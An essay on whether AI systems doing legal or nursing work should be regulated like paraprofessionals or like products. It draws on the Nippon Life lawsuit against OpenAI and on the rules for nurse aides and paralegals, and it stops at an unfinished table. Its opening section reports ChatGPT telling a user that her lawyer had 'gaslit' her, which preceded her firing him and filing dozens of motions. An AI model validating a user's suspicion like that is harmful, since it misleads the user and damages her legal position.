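# Regulating AI systems as paraprofessionals or as products

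## Two ways to regulate work done by an AI system

*Paraprofessionals*, such as nursing aides, paralegals and teaching assistants, are trained workers who do part of a profession's work under the direction of a qualified professional. AI systems have started to do some of the same work. They draft court papers and, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, help clinicians interpret lab results, dose antibiotics and answer patients' questions. Lawmakers and courts could apply two existing kinds of rules to these systems. The *occupational approach* regulates an AI system by its role, with limits, tests, supervision and discipline like those for workers. The *product approach* regulates it as something a company makes and sells, through approval, safety duties, recall and liability for defects.

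One American lawsuit already involves both approaches. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives Nippon's account of what happened next. A year later, she asked her attorney about reopening the case, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT replied that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case, then brought a new one. Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, and that suit was still pending in October.

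Nippon's complaint treats ChatGPT as an unlicensed practitioner. "ChatGPT is not an attorney," the insurer wrote, as quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*, adding that it can pass a bar exam but no state has admitted it to practise. Illinois, like other states, forbids *unauthorised practice*, which means doing work without a licence that the law reserves for licence holders. People may represent themselves, but they may not get this kind of help from an unlicensed friend, and Kalish thinks a case against such a friend would be clear-cut. OpenAI answered, in the motion to dismiss that RTÉ reported, that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not practise law. That answer is more awkward for Nippon because it sued under an old law about unlicensed individuals instead of a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services,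 which seems the obvious fit.

In a later brief, the insurer Nippon argued instead that if ChatGPT is only a tool, product liability law makes OpenAI responsible for it. *Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School post on the case, develops this argument into a full theory. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT's bar exam results, so it could foresee that people would use the chatbot as a lawyer, and it could have built in refusals, warnings about jurisdiction and outside vetting. Under this theory, a court does not have to decide whether software can practise law. But the post concedes that no court had applied product doctrine to a generative AI system in this setting.

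A third option is to treat the chatbot as the user's own tool, like a word processor. Two federal courts came close to this view on 10 February 2026, in rulings that the same post describes. Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude, because privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed human who owes duties and faces discipline. Magistrate Judge Patti protected the ChatGPT-assisted materials of a woman representing herself, on the ground that AI programs are tools, not persons. If courts applied that reasoning to Nippon's case, Dela Torre alone would be responsible.

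### What each approach looks at

Under product regulation, the regulator asks what the maker intends the product to do, whether it does that safely, and whether it is defective. Medical device law, the most developed example for AI, uses the maker's intended purpose to decide whether software counts as a device. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out a weakness in this approach. European law relies on intended purpose to separate software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one, but an AI system's influence depends on how people behave around it. A doctor who approves every suggestion without reading it is letting the software make the decisions, even if its stated purpose is only to inform them.

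General-purpose chatbots are even harder to regulate by intended use, because a company can quickly rewrite the intended use and people may go on using the product as before. The Daily Journal reports Nippon's allegation that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit users from obtaining tailored legal advice. Nippon treats the change as evidence that OpenAI already knew about the legal use. Penn LDI adds that device rules work best when a single manufacturer makes a tool for a narrow task, whereas one company may build a generative AI model, a second may tune it and a third may extend it with plug-ins.

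Occupational regulation starts from a person in a role and follows that person's conduct over time. Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR, 2025) has published the framework it uses to review the state's regulated occupations. Its reviewers first ask what harm a well-meaning but untrained person would be likely to cause by performing the service. They consider how probable, severe and permanent the harm would be, how vulnerable the clients are, and whether clients can judge the quality of what they get. Next they look at who already oversees the work, such as employers, private certifying bodies and other agencies. They then choose how heavily to regulate, from leaving the matter to the market up to a full licence with entry requirements, renewals and discipline.

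Much of this applies to AI. A client who cannot tell a good motion from a bad one is at risk whether a chatbot or an amateur wrote it. Other parts don't apply, such as how often a practitioner touches clients. OPLR counts this because sexual touching and other boundary violations are a common source of complaints against regulated workers.

The contrast is clearest where both approaches call for the same behaviour. Under American nursing guidelines, an aide should turn down any task that she lacks the training to do. The Stanford post proposes software that refuses, at system level, to give tailored legal conclusions. The aide has a duty to refuse, which she can breach, whereas refusal in the software is a design feature that a product can lack. A dispute over the aide would therefore be about what she knew and did that day, while one over the software would be about what the company could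 have built.

### The vocabulary of delegated work

A *scope of practice* defines which tasks a person in a given role may legally perform, and under what conditions. A paralegal, for example, may draft a motion but may not argue it in court. *Delegation* is when a professional hands a task to someone not otherwise authorised to do it, but stays accountable for the outcome. In some states, for example, a nurse may have a trained aide give a stable patient a routine medicine. *Supervision* is directing and checking delegated work, either as it happens or afterwards, as when a teacher reads through the quizzes that a teaching assistant has marked.

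A *licence* is legal permission to do a kind of work, such as practising law or working as a registered nurse. Nobody may do the work without one, and the issuing authority can suspend or revoke it. *Certification* is recognised proof of competence, which the law may or may not require. For example, the American Association of Medical Assistants gives medical assistants a private certification that employers value.

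The terms "licence" and "certification" cause confusion because sources define them differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes them by issuer, with governments awarding licences and non-governmental bodies issuing certifications. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes them by effect and treats certification as always voluntary. Yet an American "certified nurse aide" must hold that certificate to provide certain services in a federally regulated nursing home, so the association classes it as effectively a licence. OPLR has proposed a category called "mandatory certification". The practical test is what happens to someone who does the work without the credential, and the same test applies to any bill that would "certify" AI.

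A *registry* is a public list of people found competent for a role, which may also record proven misconduct. American states keep one for nurse aides, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) a finding of abuse stays on it permanently, with a few exceptions such as a finding made in error. Registration, by contrast, only requires people to give the state their name, address and services before they start work.

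An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) define agents in nearly the same words and argue that the European Union's AI Act, designed for conventional systems, fits them badly. ChatGPT as Dela Torre used it does not meet this definition, because she asked for each document and filed it herself. An agent could have checked the docket, drafted the motion and submitted it on one instruction. The *developer* is the company that builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to work, such as a hospital, law firm or school. Nippon's case has a developer but no such deployer, and no professional, because Dela Torre had dismissed her lawyer.

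People who manage agents already talk about them in occupational terms. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. The American Association for Physician Leadership has published advice to give each agent a role, a defined scope of authority, escalation rules and supervision. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a software engineering paper, describes agentic AI as software to which humans "delegate bounded, graduated autonomy". This language is weak evidence for adopting the occupational approach in law, because "delegate" in an engineering paper need not involve a licence or a named person who stays accountable, as it does in nursing.

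Legislators and professional bodies have begun to act too. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars non-human entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles, according to the American Academy of Nursing. This is a purely occupational rule, since it protects a title and does not regulate the software's design. The Alabama State Bar's 2026 opinion on generative and agentic AI applied lawyers' existing duties and created no new ones, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

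### Why compare AI agents with paraprofessionals

A capable AI agent is more like a paraprofessional than a doctor or lawyer because of where the authority comes from. A doctor holds authority in her own right, whereas an aide has only partial authority and relies on someone else's for anything beyond her routine duties. One proposal to license clinical AI, which Penn LDI summarises, instead takes licensed clinicians as its model.

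*National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), adopted jointly by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, shows how an aide borrows a nurse's authority. The nurse may delegate a specific activity but never nursing judgment, and she remains accountable for the patient. The aide may not pass the task on. British Columbia's version is even plainer. BCCNM's *Nurses*, a standard from the province's nursing regulator that became a bylaw in April 2026, covers care providers who have no legally defined scope of practice and who perform restricted activities because a nurse has delegated those activities to them.

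AI systems in professional work are in much the same position today. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, points out that a patient still needs a licensed physician to prescribe and a client still needs a licensed attorney to appear in court, even when a model has done much of the substantive work. The system's work counts legally because a licensed professional adopts it.

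The paraprofessional comparison is a poor guide to ability. An aide's limits reflect her short training, but an AI agent may well draft better than the lawyer who signs its work. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work current agents could take over, rates how much of a task an agent can carry out and separately records whether law, licence or professional liability requires a human to perform or sign it. As agents improve, there will be more tasks that an agent can do but is not allowed to do alone. Someone will then have to decide whether the human signature still protects anybody, and the paraprofessional comparison at least draws attention to that question.

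The obvious doubt is that software isn't a worker. A nurse can teach an aide and blame her, and an employer can dismiss her, with a registry entry to follow her to the next job. She has reasons to be careful that software lacks. She is also one person in one place. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, so a single flaw can turn up in every hospital at once, and an update can mean that the system a hospital tested in March is not the one on the ward in April. (Copying has an advantage as well: one correction can reach every copy, while aides need retraining one by one.)

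Responsibility is the strongest reason to doubt that rules for paraprofessionals suit AI systems. Under the American guidelines, the nurse is accountable for the patient's care overall, but the aide is fully responsible for the activity she accepted. If software replaces the aide, nobody holds her share of the responsibility, so rule-makers have to assign it to the developer, the deployer or the supervising professional.

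Still, twelve of the sixteen numbered responsibilities in the guidelines fall on the employer, the nurse leader and the licensed nurse rather than the aide. They include deciding which tasks anyone may delegate, keeping competence records, staying available and checking afterwards. With modest rewording, these twelve could cover delegation to an AI agent. The other four require the aide to accept only what she can do, keep up her competence, communicate with the nurse, and carry out and document the task without handing it on. A product approach would have to turn these four into design requirements.

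### The questions any set of rules must answer

Anyone writing rules for an AI agent in a professional role has to settle these questions, whether they start by treating it as a paraprofessional or as a product, and the earlier answers constrain the later ones.

1. What may the agent do? In Nippon's case the trouble began somewhere between explaining a signed release and telling a client that her lawyer was wrong.
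2. If the agent needs permission, what does the permission attach to: the system, the company behind it, or the task?
3. How does anyone establish that the agent is competent, and what would justify giving it more latitude? *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority over a skill should grow only as it demonstrates competence in that skill and a human authorises the expansion.
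4. Who supervises it, and do they check each piece of work before it takes effect or look at a sample afterwards?
5. Who answers for harm, and who has the power to correct the agent or withdraw it? *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes responsibility for medical AI errors as spread across the vendor, the institution and the clinician, with the clinician still legally exposed and the manufacturer often disclaiming liability.
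6. Who should set the limits, and whom do they protect? OPLR warns that overly restrictive occupational rules can reduce the supply of practitioners and raise prices while benefiting those who already hold licences. For people who cannot afford a lawyer, a rule that keeps AI out of legal work has a cost too.

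## How the rules for nursing aides work

Nursing aides in American nursing homes wash, dress, feed and move residents. Federal rules cover how they train, how states test them and who checks their work. Most of these rules go back to the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987, which Congress passed after an expert committee reported poor care in many homes. The rules are now in Part 483 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

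The rules bind the employer more than the aide. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, imposes the rules as conditions of payment. Gayed (2026), in *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms*, points out that a nursing home cannot operate if it cannot bill those programmes. Federal law stops a nursing home from employing an untrained person as an aide to help an old man dress, but it does not stop an untrained neighbour from helping him.

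### From hiring to working alone

Suppose that a nursing home in Wyoming hires Rosa, who has never done care work, on 2 March. The home may use her as an aide for up to four months before she has passed any test, but only while she is a full-time employee in a state-approved training programme, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under CMS's *State Operations Manual*, which inspectors work from, a testing-only programme does not count. So Rosa has until early July to qualify. An agency worker who comes in for a weekend must have qualified already.

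Rosa's course must last at least 75 hours, which is less than two full-time weeks. Before she has any direct contact with residents, she must spend 16 hours on communication, infection control, emergencies (including the Heimlich manoeuvre), and residents' independence and rights. The curriculum then covers basic nursing skills, personal care and the needs of people with dementia, according to *Fact Sheet CNA Training Curriculum* (2023) from the advocacy website NursingHome411. At least 16 of the 75 hours must be supervised practice. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, explains that the trainee performs tasks on an actual person, directly supervised by a registered nurse or a licensed practical nurse (whose training is shorter). That nurse need not be the course instructor.

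Rosa then takes a two-part test. She takes a written or oral exam, whichever she prefers, and demonstrates care tasks that the examiners pick at random from a pool of things aides normally do. She must pass both parts, and the state must give her at least three attempts. A pass shows that she could do a handful of tasks correctly on one day. The home must also make sure its aides have the skills that its own residents' care plans call for.

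Around thirty states require more than the federal minimum of 75 hours of training. *Nursing Assistant Training Requirements by State*, a table from PHI, a research and advocacy organisation for care workers, lists Wisconsin at 120 hours, 32 of them clinical, and Wyoming at the federal minimum of 75, 16 of them clinical. North Carolina does not approve a course just because it provides 75 hours. Its regulator works out with each training programme how many hours the job now needs, according to NCDHHS's *Education Requirements*. In 2008 the Institute of Medicine, which advises Congress on health, recommended raising the federal minimum to 120 hours, but it is still 75.

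States also approve the training courses. Under the eCFR's *State review and approval of nurse aide training and competency evaluation programs*, an approval lasts at most two years, and the state must visit before renewing it. A course loses its approval if it refuses unannounced visits. It also loses approval if the nursing home running it has recently paid a substantial fine, unless CMS accepts that the fine was unrelated to the quality of hands-on care. It makes some sense to keep beginners from learning a badly run home's habits, though such a home may also have the most trouble finding aides.

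During the pandemic, nursing homes could hire aides without the usual course or registry listing from 2 April 2020 to 6 June 2022, according to a chart from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS, 2024). The four-month limit applies again to anyone hired since July 2022.

Once Rosa has qualified, the home must review her performance at least once every 12 months and base further training on the result. AAPACN's *Creating a Process for Compliance with F947*, written for nurse managers, gives the minimum amount of training as 12 hours a year. It suggests role plays for skills that a manager rarely gets to watch, such as responding when a resident has wandered off.

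### What the registry records

Before Rosa works as a qualified aide, the home must confirm with the state's nurse aide registry that she passed. It must also consult every other state registry it believes may hold information about her. Her registry entry lists her name, identifying details, the date she qualified and any official finding that she abused or neglected a resident or misused a resident's property.

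In North Carolina, a finding against an aide takes several steps, according to NCDHHS. The accusation first appears as "pending" on the state's wider list of health care personnel. Investigators may visit the home, read records and interview the resident, the accused and any witnesses. If they do not substantiate the accusation, the state removes the pending listing. If they do, the state notifies the aide by certified letter before it enters the finding, and she can ask for a hearing. The state also enters the finding on the aide registry if the victim was a nursing home resident.

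The state must then report the finding within 10 working days. According to the federal text on FindLaw, the report goes to the aide, the home where the incident happened, her current employer if that is a different home, and the registry. Only the state agency that inspects homes may report a finding to the registry, so an employer cannot add one by itself. The entry includes the outcome of any hearing and the aide's statement if she disputes the finding.

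From then on, no home that takes Medicare or Medicaid money may employ her, in any state. This is harsher than the usual discipline for a licensed nurse, whose board can reprimand her, restrict her practice or suspend her for a time. The one exception is that an aide with a single finding of neglect can petition the state after a year to remove her name, if her record shows no pattern.

If Rosa goes 24 months in a row without paid nursing or care work, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the registry to remove her entry, unless it includes a finding. She then has to take a new course or at least a new test.

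These rules depend on states keeping the registry up to date. AAPC's *Survey News to Use* reports that when the federal health department's inspector general (OIG) checked in the mid-2000s, at least 24 of the 38 states analysed had missed the 10-day deadline. Of 1,978 aides with recent findings, 450 had no updated record after the deadline, and 236 of those still had none three months later. During those months, another home could have checked the registry, as the law requires, and hired one of these aides in good faith. These figures are old, but a registry for AI systems would need the same upkeep.

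### Handing over a task

Passing the test qualifies Rosa for routine care. When a nurse tells her to bathe a resident, that is an assignment under the national delegation guidelines from the nursing bodies ANA and NCSBN. Giving her a task outside routine care is delegation. Typical examples are medicines, injections, urinary catheters, tube feeding and wound dressings. WTCS's *Delegation and Supervision*, a nursing textbook, says an aide may do these only with advanced training and a written policy that allows it. Her competence has to be specific to the task, so being good with catheters does not qualify her to dress wounds.

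The nurse decides by going through the "five rights":

1. Right task. The activity is in the aide's job description or in the employer's written procedures, which also set its limits.
2. Right circumstance. The patient's condition is stable. If it changes, the aide tells the nurse, who must reassess the patient and decide whether the delegation still makes sense.
3. Right person. The nurse, the employer and the aide are each responsible for making sure that the aide has the skill.
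4. Right directions and communication. The nurse gives instructions for this patient, including what to record and when to report back. The aide can ask questions and must agree to take the task on. She may not change anything without asking first.
5. Right supervision and evaluation. The nurse monitors the work, stays ready to step in, follows up with the aide afterwards and looks at how the patient did.

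The guidelines give little argument for their ban on delegating nursing judgement, but the five rights would not work without the ban. Each right relies on a nurse who has judged the patient, the aide and the circumstances. If she delegates that judgement too, nobody is in a position to notice that the task has become unsafe, and she is accountable for a decision she did not make. So an aide can take a blood pressure and write down 88 over 50, but a nurse decides what the reading means. In an example from WTCS, an aide may remind a patient to keep his oxygen tube in place while he eats, but may not teach him about it.

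In practice the line is less clear. An aide with three call lights flashing needs some kind of judgement to choose which resident to see first. The guidelines deal with this mainly by having the aide report anything unusual and by keeping a nurse within reach.

Whether a task is fine to delegate can depend on the resident, as the rules on feeding show. In 2003 CMS allowed nursing homes to use paid feeding assistants, who have much less training than aides, to help at mealtimes. Under CMS's *Requirements for Paid Feeding Assistants in Long Term Care Facilities*, the assistants must complete a state-approved course and work under a registered or licensed practical nurse. They may feed only residents without complicated feeding problems, which include trouble swallowing, repeated inhalation of food or fluid into the lungs, and tube feeding.

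For example, Tom works in the home's laundry and has done the course. At lunch the nurse has two residents who need help. Mrs Hill has arthritis and cannot grip a spoon, but she is well and eats ordinary food. Mr Cole had a stroke nine days ago and coughs when he drinks. The home's policy covers feeding (right task) and Tom has the training (right person). For Mrs Hill the circumstance is right too, so the nurse tells Tom to keep her sitting upright, offer small mouthfuls and write down how much she eats. The nurse passes the table during the meal and checks again at the end.

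The nurse cannot send Tom to feed Mr Cole, although the spoon and the tray are the same. Whoever feeds Mr Cole has to judge at each mouthful whether he has swallowed and whether a change in his voice means that food has gone the wrong way. If Mrs Hill begins to cough halfway through her soup, Tom has to stop and call the nurse, because feeding her may no longer be a task the nurse can delegate.

It also shows who would be responsible for what. If the nurse had sent Tom to Mr Cole, she would be responsible for that bad decision. If Tom had fed Mrs Hill lying flat against instructions, he would be responsible, but the nurse would still have to account for how she supervised him. If the home had put him at the table without the course, the home would have failed first. *Five Rights of Nursing Delegation*, a reference article for clinicians, says the nurse keeps accountability, which it defines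 as legal liability for her actions.

### Supervision on a ward and in a patient's home

In a nursing home or on a hospital ward, a nurse is usually nearby. Federal rules require a nursing home to put a licensed nurse in charge of every shift, so Rosa has someone to call at three in the morning. The nurse can also walk past an open door and see how Rosa is lifting a resident.

Home health aides get similar training (75 hours, with at least 16 in the classroom before at least 16 of supervised practice, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020)), but they work with nobody senior in the house. In place of on-site supervision, 42 CFR 484.80 requires periodic checks. If the patient is also getting skilled care such as nursing or physical therapy, a registered nurse or another suitable professional who knows the case must assess the aide's services at least every 14 days. The aide does not have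 to be there, according to CMS guidance. Enzo Health's *Supervisory Visit*, a software company's glossary entry, adds that live video can replace the visit no more than once per patient in a 60-day episode of care.

For a patient who gets only aide services, a registered nurse must visit in person every 60 days. If a visit raises a concern and the aide is not present, CMS (2024) also requires the visiting professional to attend the aide's next scheduled visit and watch her work. If the concern proves justified, the aide must pass a competency test on that skill again. Routine observations also take place once a year for aides whose patients get skilled care and twice a year for other aides.

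An aide who comes every weekday makes ten unwatched visits between one 14-day assessment and the next, and about forty between the 60-day visits. The nurse mostly checks results and asks the patient how things are going, which works when the patient can answer. Someone with advanced dementia may not be able to say that the aide skipped the bath.

Hospice care has its own 14-day rule, which requires the nurse to visit in person, according to *OIG Report on RN Hospice Aide Supervisory Visits and Quality of Care* (2019), an alert from NHPCO, the hospice industry's association. The inspector general's report that prompted the alert found that nurses had not always made these visits on time.

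### Missed care and work beyond training

Delegated care often goes wrong because something is left undone, such as turning a patient, walking him to the window, or helping him finish lunch. For *Critical Thinking, Delegation, and Missed Care in Nursing Practice*, Bittner and Gravlin (2009) held focus groups with 27 hospital nurses, who described routine care going undone after they had delegated it. The nurses attributed much of this to poor communication with the assistant and a failure to follow up, which correspond to two of the five rights of delegation, directions and supervision.

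Missed care seems to matter for survival. Ball, Bruyneel, Aiken and colleagues (2018), in *Post-operative mortality, missed care and nurse staffing in nine countries*, combined nurse surveys with the records of more than 420,000 surgical patients in 300 European hospitals. Where nurses reported 10% more necessary care left undone, patients had 16% higher odds of dying within 30 days. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death, and missed care accounted for part of that association. The measure of missed care is rough because the nurses were reporting on their own work.

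Aides and other staff also end up doing tasks they were never taught. NursingHome411 (2017) describes an inspection case in which a staff member made an unsafe transfer with a mechanical lift, a hoist for moving people who cannot stand. She told inspectors she did not know how to use it. The inspectors faulted the home for not making sure its staff could operate the equipment. Under the delegation guidelines, the worker should have refused, but refusing may be hard for a new employee on a short-staffed shift with a resident waiting to get out of bed.

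### What happens when aides replace nurses

Aides cost less than nurses, which gives employers a reason to use more aides and fewer nurses. Aiken, Sloane, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals*, tested how this affects patients. They surveyed 13,077 nurses in 243 hospitals in Belgium, England, Finland, Ireland, Spain and Switzerland, and matched the answers to the discharge records of 275,519 surgical patients in 188 of those hospitals. They calculated the share of each hospital's bedside staff who were professional nurses and compared death rates, adjusting for how sick the patients were and for hospital features, including overall staffing.

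The odds of death were 11% lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in professional nurses' share of caregivers. The average hospital had six caregivers for every 25 patients, four of them professional nurses. Replacing one of those nurses with an assistant cuts the nurses' share from 67% to 50%, which raises the odds of death by 21% in the model. Patients and nurses also gave worse ratings to hospitals where nurses made up a smaller share of caregivers.

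Results from the United States are similar. Lasater and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative Models of Nurse Staffing May Be Dangerous in High-Stakes Hospital Care*, analysed about 6.5 million Medicare patients in 2,676 hospitals. When the share of registered nurses among nursing staff was 10 percentage points lower, patients had 7% higher odds of dying in hospital, longer stays and slightly more readmissions. The researchers estimated that cutting the share by that much nationwide would cause nearly 11,000 avoidable deaths a year.

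Both studies compare different hospitals at a single point in time, and a hospital that employs many nurses probably does other things well too. The statistics can adjust for those differences only if somebody measured them. Lasater also belongs to the research group that Aiken founded, so the American paper is not a fully independent check on the European one.

In *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, Griffiths, Maruotti, Recio Saucedo and colleagues (2019) avoided part of the problem by following 138,133 patients through the wards of a single English hospital over three years. They compared each ward with its own usual staffing, so differences between hospitals could not distort the result. Each day that a patient spent on a ward with fewer registered nurses than usual raised the risk of death by 3%. Deaths were also more common when wards had too few assistants or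 unusually many. The second result would not be expected if assistants could make up for missing nurses.

None of this means that aides are bad for patients. In American nursing homes, where aides give most of the care, a large study for CMS in 2001 found that residents did better with more aide time, up to about 2.8 hours per resident per day. The hospital studies count against swapping nurses for aides. They cannot say exactly why the swap does harm, but the delegation rules suggest one likely reason. Each assistant adds work that a nurse must hand out, watch and follow up, and a ward that trades a nurse for an assistant has more of that work and fewer people who may do it. (Anyone who has to check an AI agent's output will have limited hours too.)

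### Minimum staffing rules in 2026

No federal rule now sets how many hours of care a nursing home resident must get. In 2024 CMS adopted a rule requiring at least 3.48 hours per resident per day, including at least 2.45 from aides and 0.55 from registered nurses, and a registered nurse on site around the clock. It never took full effect. Federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down its main parts in 2025, Congress then barred CMS from enforcing it until 2034, and CMS repealed the minimums in December 2025.

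The remaining text requires "sufficient" staff with the right skills. A home must have licensed nurses and aides on duty 24 hours a day and a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours every day. The eight-hour minimum is the same for a home with 40 residents as for one with 140, and for the other sixteen hours a licensed practical nurse may be the most senior person in the building. Homes that cannot recruit at local wages can apply for a waiver of these minimum hours. Homes must also post the number of residents and the hours that nurses and aides worked on each shift, so families can calculate staff hours per resident.

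States may set stricter rules, and some do. California requires its nursing homes to provide 3.5 hours of direct care per resident per day, including 2.4 hours from aides. It is also the best-known state with fixed nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals, where a nurse on a general ward may have no more than five patients.

Federal policy has moved towards recruiting staff and reducing paperwork. In October 2026 CMS (2026) and the states launched a $275 million program offering nurses and nursing students interested in working in a nursing home up to $40,000 towards their student loans. The following month, Gayed reports, the agency proposed dropping a requirement that states report how much of their Medicaid payments to nursing homes goes to care workers' pay. It also asked for comments on letting physician assistants and nurse practitioners make some of the nursing home visits that only doctors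 may make now.

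## How the rules for paralegals work

Paralegals research the law, interview clients and draft documents for lawyers. In most American states they need no licence, course or test. A law firm can hire Ben, who has never worked in an office, on Monday and have him drafting a tenant's answer to an eviction claim on Tuesday. No state registry lists him, so the next firm has no equivalent of the nurse aide registry to check. The state regulates his work through his supervising lawyer, Ms Ortiz, who can lose her licence for supervising him badly.

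These rules are nearly the opposite of those for nursing aides, and the difference makes some sense. An aide's mistake affects the resident immediately, while most of a paralegal's work is on paper, so a lawyer who reviews it can catch mistakes before they do harm.

### What the lawyer must do

Each state writes its own conduct rules for lawyers, usually by adapting a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), the country's main voluntary association of lawyers. Model Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who work for a lawyer. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) has the same three paragraphs as the ABA's version.

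Paragraph (a) requires partners and other managers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the firm has measures in place, such as training and conflict checks, so that its nonlawyers act consistently with a lawyer's duties. *Good Help* (Fucile, 2024), a column in Washington State's bar magazine, describes a paralegal who moved between firms on opposite sides of a large commercial lawsuit. The new firm did not wall the paralegal off from the case until shortly after the move. The other side tried to have the firm removed from the case, and the firm avoided removal only after depositions and a court hearing.

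Paragraph (b) puts a similar duty on whoever directly supervises the person. In a 2001 case, a paralegal was reviewing files that a client had kept from his time as an executive at the company he was suing. Nobody had told the paralegal what to do if he came across the company's privileged emails. He viewed 972 of them and moved them into the firm's database, and the judge disqualified the whole firm.

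Paragraph (c) makes a lawyer responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct as if it were her own if she ordered it, or knew the specifics and approved. She is also responsible if she was a manager or the nonlawyer's direct supervisor, learned of the conduct while there was still time to prevent or reduce the harm, and took no reasonable steps to do so. In 2004, Washington's Supreme Court disbarred a lawyer who had learned that her office manager was systematically overbilling clients and had let it continue.

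Paragraph (c) depends on what the lawyer knew, but a lawyer who knew nothing can still face discipline for failing to supervise. In another Washington case, in 2008, an assistant ran a cheque fraud through a lawyer's client account. The lawyer didn't know about the fraud, but the court disciplined him because he had left the account entirely to the assistant. The distinction between knowing and supervising matters more with software, because a lawyer who hasn't read a chatbot's draft doesn't know what is in it.

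The rule sets no interval for reviewing work, unlike the 14-day check on home health aides, and no limit on how many paralegals one lawyer may supervise. Usually a court or disciplinary board decides, after something has gone wrong, whether the supervision was reasonable. Under the Massachusetts comments, lawyers should take into account that nonlawyers have no legal training and face no professional discipline.

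### What a paralegal may and may not do

The second part of the design is the ban on unauthorised practice. The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* sets out Model Rule 5.5(a), which also forbids lawyers to help someone else break this ban. If Ms Ortiz lends her name to a business that Ben runs alone, she has broken the conduct rules for lawyers, and Ben may have committed a crime.

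Suppose a tenant comes to the firm with an eviction notice. Ben may interview her, collect the lease and rent receipts, look up how much notice the landlord had to give, and draft her answer to the court. If she asks him whether she should accept the landlord's offer of two extra weeks, he may take the question to Ms Ortiz and bring back her reply. He may not answer it himself, even if he has seen many tenants face the same choice and knows what Ms Ortiz will say.

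*Office of Bar Counsel* (2020), a Wyoming bar journal column, states that a lawyer may never delegate taking on a client, setting the fee, or responsibility for a legal opinion. The ABA's ethics committee took a similar position on client intake in 2023. According to Fucile, it allowed trained nonlawyers to gather information for a conflict check and answer general questions about the fee agreement, but left a client's specific legal questions to the lawyer.

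Paralegals also may not represent clients in court, although some government agencies let them do so at agency hearings. The Social Security Administration, for example, accepts representatives who are not lawyers.

A Washington appeals court held in 2001 that paralegals must meet a lawyer's standard of care if they provide legal services knowing that no supervising lawyer is responsible for the case. A higher court later reversed the decision on other grounds. Some states also restrict who can use the title "paralegal". Florida's *Rule 4-5.3* requires anyone who offers services to the public under that title to work under a lawyer or law firm.

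### California's stricter version

In California, *Business and Professions Code section 6450* (Public.Law) defines a paralegal as someone who does substantial legal work that a lawyer specifically delegates, directs and supervises. It lists typical tasks, including case planning, research, interviews, and drafting and analysing documents. A paralegal may also use technical information to make an independent decision, as long as it goes to the lawyer as a recommendation.

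California's prohibitions are more detailed than those in most states. A California paralegal may not give legal advice, represent a client in court, or set the fee a client pays. She may not select, explain, draft or recommend a legal document for anyone except her supervising lawyer. She also may not work as a paralegal for a private individual who is not a lawyer, which rules out the obvious way to sell her services directly.

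In California, a new paralegal also needs a certificate from an ABA-approved programme, or a certificate or degree from another accredited institution with at least 24 semester units of law-related courses. Someone with a degree in any subject can qualify instead through a year of law-related work under an experienced lawyer, who must declare in writing that the person is competent. Until the end of 2003, people with only a high school diploma could qualify through three years of such work.

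A California paralegal must complete four hours of training in legal ethics and four in law every two years. She certifies this to her supervising lawyer and keeps the records herself. No state office tests or registers paralegals, so even in California it is left to the lawyer to check that they are qualified.

Under later sections of the code, a paralegal who serves the public without a lawyer can be fined up to $2,500 for each customer and jailed for up to a year for a repeat offence. The lawyer who uses a paralegal is liable for harm from the paralegal's negligence or misconduct. Unlike liability under paragraph (c) of the ABA's rule, this liability does not depend on what the lawyer knew.

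### Licences to work without a lawyer

People who cannot get a lawyer get no help from a system that requires paralegals to work through lawyers. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Several states have responded by licensing some nonlawyers to advise clients directly.

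Washington was the first state to license nonlawyers to do some legal work. Its Supreme Court set up a board in 2001 to police the unauthorised practice of law. The board found that people were buying legal help from nonlawyers, some of it deceptive and overpriced, and proposed licensing trained people to do some of this work. The state bar's governors rejected the idea twice before the court approved the "limited license legal technician" in 2012, for family law only.

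The entry requirements were hard to meet. Candidates needed an associate degree that included 45 credit hours in an approved paralegal programme, further courses in family law, and passes in three exams. They also had to work 3,000 hours under a lawyer, although Washington requires no supervised hours from aspiring lawyers.

| State | Opened | Fields | Supervised hours | People licensed |
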